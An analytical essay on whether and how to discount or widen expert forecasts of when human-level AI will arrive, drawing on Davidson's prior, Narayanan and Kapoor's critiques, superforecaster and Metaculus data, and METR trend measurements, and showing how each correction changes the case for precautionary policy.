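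He gets this range from the history of comparable efforts. For example, he lists 11 major goals that scientists and engineers achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. They still matter a great deal, because the first-year chance affects the result more than anything else in the calculation:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
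| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's central choice) | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

The decades of failure matter less than people might expect. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of success by 2036 below about 5% on these grounds must have believed, before the research started, that it would probably take hundreds of years.

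The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, the central figure for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems, the figure is 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so Davidson expected many more attempts in the coming years than in a typical earlier period. He weighed these versions together, allowed a 10% chance that the milestone is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. For 2100, his central figure was 20% and his range 5% to 35%.

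The more a reader discounts the expert's forecast, the more Davidson's range matters. The expert's widened forecast gives a 67% chance within 16 years, the period Davidson's figures cover. An equally weighted average of this forecast and the prior is between 34% and 42%, depending on which end of Davidson's range the prior comes from. If the expert gets only a tenth of the weight, the average is between 8% and 23%.

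Davidson intended his figures as a starting point to be updated with other evidence. He deliberately left out how capable AI already was and how quickly it was improving. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the chance of reaching the milestone in the next few years, because the best systems were far from it. Systems have improved greatly since then, so that reason is now much weaker. A reader who moves a current expert's forecast towards Davidson's 2021 figures also discounts whatever the expert has learned from that progress.

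## Should AI timelines be discounted, or only given wider error bars?

People who know this track record disagree about how to apply it to AI timelines. Some would give the timelines little or no weight, some would keep the central date and widen the range around it, and others would move the date earlier because of the recent misses. The choice matters a great deal for near-term estimates. If a forecast's median is ten years away, the chance of human-level AI within five years can be below 1% under one correction and 50% under another.

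### Does anything justify the numbers?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or showing a good record on other forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

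Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. The accident records of similar drivers are a good one for a car insurer, and choosing a slightly different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder for a country's exit from the eurozone, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

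Forecasters can sometimes rely on theory when they have no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it would need as much as the human brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than any in the asteroid calculation.

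A good track record on ordinary questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Telling them apart reliably by their Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts.

That is a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of a very small risk, but it hardly applies to AI timelines, where people mostly disagree about much larger probabilities. Suppose two people forecast a series of similar events that each have a 20% chance of happening, and one says 20% every time while the other says 50%. After about 25 independent questions, the first forecaster will have the better score 95% of the time. Because the outcomes of AI questions are so closely related, it would take more of them, but far fewer than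 a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction. They think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy, and that success in predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. They object mainly to how forecasters define the milestones. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question measured parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy. Anyone who cites their essay as a reason to ignore all AI timelines is applying it more broadly than they do.

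AI timelines still lack a good reference class, since human-level AI has never arrived before. Davidson's attempt to build a prior from loosely similar projects gave probabilities of human-level AI by 2036 ranging from 1% to 18%. The lack of similar cases weakens a confident forecast of 2100 as much as one of 2030. It justifies a wider range, but it can justify a later date only if the reader has some other reason to expect a long wait.

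Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities can be useful in policy even for rare or unique events in systems that aren't purely physical.

### Should readers ignore people with something to sell?

The leaders of AI companies have a reason to say that human-level AI is close, because it helps them raise money. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists this problem and the weaknesses of four other groups. The table gives the date by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI. The groups defined AGI differently, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

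| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Incentive to exaggerate; too optimistic in the past |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 | Seem unusually interested in AI |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | Selected partly for interest in AI |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Inconsistent answers; no expertise in forecasting |
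| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Less knowledge of AI; some forecasts already wrong |

Ignoring the company leaders wouldn't remove the early dates. Metaculus users and Samotsvety also gave a 25% chance before 2030, though neither group runs an AI company. By February 2026, the Metaculus date for a 25% chance had moved later, to 2029, and the median was 2033.

If a chief executive would say "five years" whatever the real prospects were, the statement contains no information, and readers should keep their previous estimate rather than move it later. Moving a date later requires some idea of how much the speaker exaggerates. For short-range claims, Todd's review suggests that company leaders' predicted dates were too early by a year or less. 80,000 Hours thinks the leaders' views deserve some weight because they see new systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

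Other groups have biases too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that a high estimate of the danger can signal commitment within the AI safety community. Both would tend to make forecasts too dramatic. Fear of ridicule can make forecasts too cautious, and may have done so among energy experts who predicted solar panel prices.

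Sceptics also cite the failed predictions of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Those failures are a fair reason to distrust confident claims that human-level AI is near, but they are weak evidence of how much longer it will take, since decades of failure barely lowered the yearly chance of achieving it in Davidson's calculation.

### What is left after rejecting a forecast?

A government that ignores AI timelines still has to decide whether to prepare for human-level AI arriving in the next few years. If it does nothing, it is acting as though early arrival is unlikely or preparation isn't worthwhile. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar objection, asking how they could reject forecasts as unreliable and still be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risks.

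Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides have different burdens of proof. In their view, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so advocates of restrictions have to justify their numbers. This is a principle about when governments may use their power. Someone can accept it and still think human-level AI will probably arrive within ten years, so it isn't a reason to expect a later date.

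Narayanan and Kapoor also predict, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that AI will transform the economy over decades. They describe this as their median outcome but give no probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that when people ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be much like 2025.

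Their policy advice also depends on these expectations. They recommend cautiously promoting competition and open AI models for now, though they acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This advice is reasonable if such an AI is unlikely to appear soon, but much riskier if it has a 30% chance of appearing within three years.

People who discount AI experts often turn to superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if any estimates of AI risk deserved trust, they were those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, while the median for all the experts in the tournament was 2046. The milestone required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test designed to expose it, answer questions in many fields,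 solve job-interview programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game.

But the superforecasters didn't have one consistent timeline. They gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, but in a survey after the tournament they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey used a stricter definition based on cheap AI fully replacing human labour, which may explain some of the difference. Trusting the superforecasters could therefore mean accepting a median of 2060 or a date well after 2070.

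On the AI questions that have since resolved, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes less probability than the AI specialists did. Discounting the specialists in favour of the superforecasters would have made those forecasts worse. This doesn't show who is right about 2060, but a reader can't assume that the later forecast is safer.

### The case for widening alone

The evidence across fields supports widening the error bars more consistently than discounting the timelines. Experts' ranges were too narrow in several fields, but the direction of their errors varied. Correcting US energy projections for their past bias usually made them less accurate.

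Opinions about AI have also reversed quickly. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away, but the forecast date then slipped by two years in the year to February 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. It described AI as unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by then. A few months later, several new models in a row exceeded expectations, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved back toward shorter timelines. Someone who had taken the slower progress of 2025 as evidence of a lasting bias in forecasts, and corrected for it, would have done so just before these models made the correction wrong.

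A forecast can have a wide range and still be definite about the near term, which answers the objection that a range like "between next year and 2150" is too wide to act on. In 2022, the superforecasters' 90% interval for advanced AI spanned 85 years, from 2035 to 2120, but it left only a 5% chance of arrival before 2035. A reader who widens a forecast should therefore check how much of the extra probability falls in the next few years.

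A better objection is that widening the error bars keeps the expert's central date even when a simple trend would give a better one. Measured trends beat expert judgement for many technologies. With AI, though, choosing the trend has been hard. In January 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person about five hours, succeeding half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that month that the length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and that the prediction was higher because progress seemed to have sped up.

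By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low. A forecast from the long-run trend would have been even lower. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it's unclear how far off either forecast was. But the example suggests that replacing judgement with a trend isn't enough when the trend may be changing.

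Some philosophers would restrict forecasts to questions that people can understand reasonably well today. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar defends thinking ahead about AI's effects, but only within a clearly defined technological horizon. For AI timelines, this would mean using detailed forecasts for the next few years and relying more on a broad prior after that, as weather forecasters use the seasonal average beyond about two weeks.

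### Should recent misses move timelines earlier?

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low since 2022, and ignoring that bias would be a mistake if it continues. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Many other people reconsidered at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. Because so many of these changes followed the same METR report, they are much weaker evidence than as many independent reassessments would be.

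The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have reacted too strongly to METR's report, which is about how quickly AI is automating AI research at one company. People with later timelines often accept that AI research may be automated soon, but doubt that an AI that excels at it would quickly become better than experts in every other field, because that might require data that is slow to collect. METR's report doesn't cover that step.

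Tadepalli also thinks the speed-up owes less to AI than many people believe. Another possible cause is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. In one model, doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without extra help from AI.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers are also shaky. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had previously used a more cautious figure of 7, but then calculated that a company with a speed-up that large should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to keep using the newest models instead of an older one. By the same calculation, that implies AI makes them about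 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

Lifland and colleagues had estimated that AI increased the pace by 70%. OpenAI's survey doesn't refute that figure, because it covers a different company and compares new models with older ones rather than with no AI. But the gap between 10% and 70% shows how uncertain the main evidence for the earlier dates is.

Benchmark scores may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task length at which AI should succeed 80% of the time, based on benchmarks, with the length at which it succeeds that often on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark length was 33 times the length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google.

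A 33-fold gap in task length may mean a shorter delay than it appears to, because it amounts to about five doublings. At the 2025 pace of one doubling about every three and a half months, AI performance on real work would be about a year and a half behind performance on benchmarks. At the slower average pace since 2019, it would be two and a half to three years behind. If the gap stays the same, a timeline based directly on benchmarks should be moved later by roughly that much. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would mean a longer delay. The delay could also be shorter, because some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, hasn't published comparable data.

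Forecasters who helped with AI 2027 also disagree about how to interpret recent progress. One of them, the forecasting company FutureSearch, expects a takeoff driven by AI research to take much longer than the scenario describes.

A reader who is unsure whether the recent bias will continue doesn't have to choose between ignoring it and applying it in full. In the earlier example of ten missed forecasts that counted as only two independent ones, the reader ended up about 45% sure that forecasters were biased. Suppose the bias, if it exists, means that real waits are half as long as forecasters say. For the expert whose median is 10 years, the stated chance of arrival within five years is 10%. With the bias it would be 50%. The reader's own figure should then be:

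0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 10% = 28%

The chance of a wait longer than 20 years falls only from 10% to 6%. Being partly convinced of a bias therefore widens the forecast mostly on the early side. Even 45% may be too high, because the misses were in forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over a few years, not of human-level AI.

### Do economic effects need a different correction?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own delays, so the essay's argument doesn't depend on AI capabilities improving slowly. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories had to reorganise their buildings and work to benefit from it. The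 AI system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. In 2025 they supported their claim of slow adoption by noting that, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

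They also think AI's effects on society are harder to predict than its technical progress. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like, which they call eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, even about their direction. One essay is limited evidence, but it suggests that forecasts of social effects need wider ranges than forecasts of capabilities.

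Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on jobs and output by now, so forecasts of its economic effects don't all need to move later. Slow adoption is better treated as an additional wait after human-level AI arrives. If human-level AI is 10 years away and large economic effects take another 15, those effects are 25 years away, but the forecast for human-level AI doesn't change. Both waits are uncertain, so the range for the economic effects should allow for errors in each.

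Misuse of AI can come much sooner than its economic benefits. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson discussed whether AI is a normal technology. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but not their view of the risks. They agree that the two need separate arguments, because a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Adding 15 years to a capability timeline might be sensible when forecasting mass unemployment, but it would be a serious mistake when forecasting cyberattacks.

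AI companies can also use their own models without waiting for other businesses to adopt them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to the original essay, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI will change human life more than any earlier technology.

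### What the corrections do to a decision

Suppose a government is considering a precaution that will help only if human-level AI arrives within five years. On a simple calculation, the precaution is worth its cost if:

chance of arrival within five years × loss avoided > cost

A precaution is therefore worthwhile if the chance is above 20% when it would avoid a loss five times its cost, or above 2% when the loss is fifty times its cost. The table applies these thresholds to the expert whose median forecast is 10 years. The corrections are the same as in the earlier examples, and "Discounted" means an equal-weight average of the widened forecast's probabilities and those of the 40-year prior.

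| Treatment of the forecast | Within 5 years | More than 20 years | Precaution avoiding 5 times its cost | Precaution avoiding 50 times its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 10% | 10% | No | Yes |
| Shifted later (waits doubled) | 0.5% | 50% | No | No |
| Shifted earlier (waits halved) | 50% | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Widened | 26% | 26% | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted | 14% | 50% | No | Yes |
| 45% chance that waits are half as long | 28% | 6% | Yes | Yes |

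Whether to discount a forecast or only widen its error bars hardly matters for a precaution that costs much less than the loss it would avoid. Only a large and confident shift toward later dates would rule out such a precaution, and the forecasting record gives little support for one. The choice matters most for expensive measures, because widening the forecast can justify a measure that was not justified before, and discounting the widened forecast can reverse that result. Discounting the expert's forecast without widening it first would give a chance of only 6%.

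Widening the forecast also raises the chance that AI takes more than 20 years to arrive, from 10% to 26%. This makes long-term plans such as training doctors or building a railway more worthwhile, while also making it more worthwhile to prepare for early arrival. A wide forecast can therefore be a reason to do both rather than nothing.

The same applies to individuals. Narayanan says that someone who expects AI to replace their work within a few years might try to make as much money as possible before then, while someone who expects AI to make skilled people more productive should spend those years developing skills. He favours building skills and warns that people who chase money may waste the best time in history to learn. With a 26% chance of human-level AI within five years and the same chance of a wait longer than twenty, committing entirely to either plan would be risky.

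80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding a plane that 30% of experts say will explode. Nobody would board just because the experts disagreed. This is a good argument against requiring a consensus before acting, but the comparison makes caution seem to have few downsides, since a passenger can usually take another flight. Slowing AI development could delay medical and scientific benefits, and it requires agreement among competing companies and countries.

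Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions could make people less safe by concentrating the technology in a few companies and leaving society unprepared if the controls fail. If they are right, the "loss avoided" in the formula could be negative, and no probability of early arrival would justify the policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay instead recommends measures that would help whether AI advances quickly or slowly, such as early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. These would pass the test in nearly every row of the table if they are cheap and work as intended.

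Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that if AI is going to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or substantially slow development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Because a pause would have such large downsides, the case for it depends heavily on how likely this is in the near term. It also depends on whether a pause would work, and we can't learn that by correcting a timeline.
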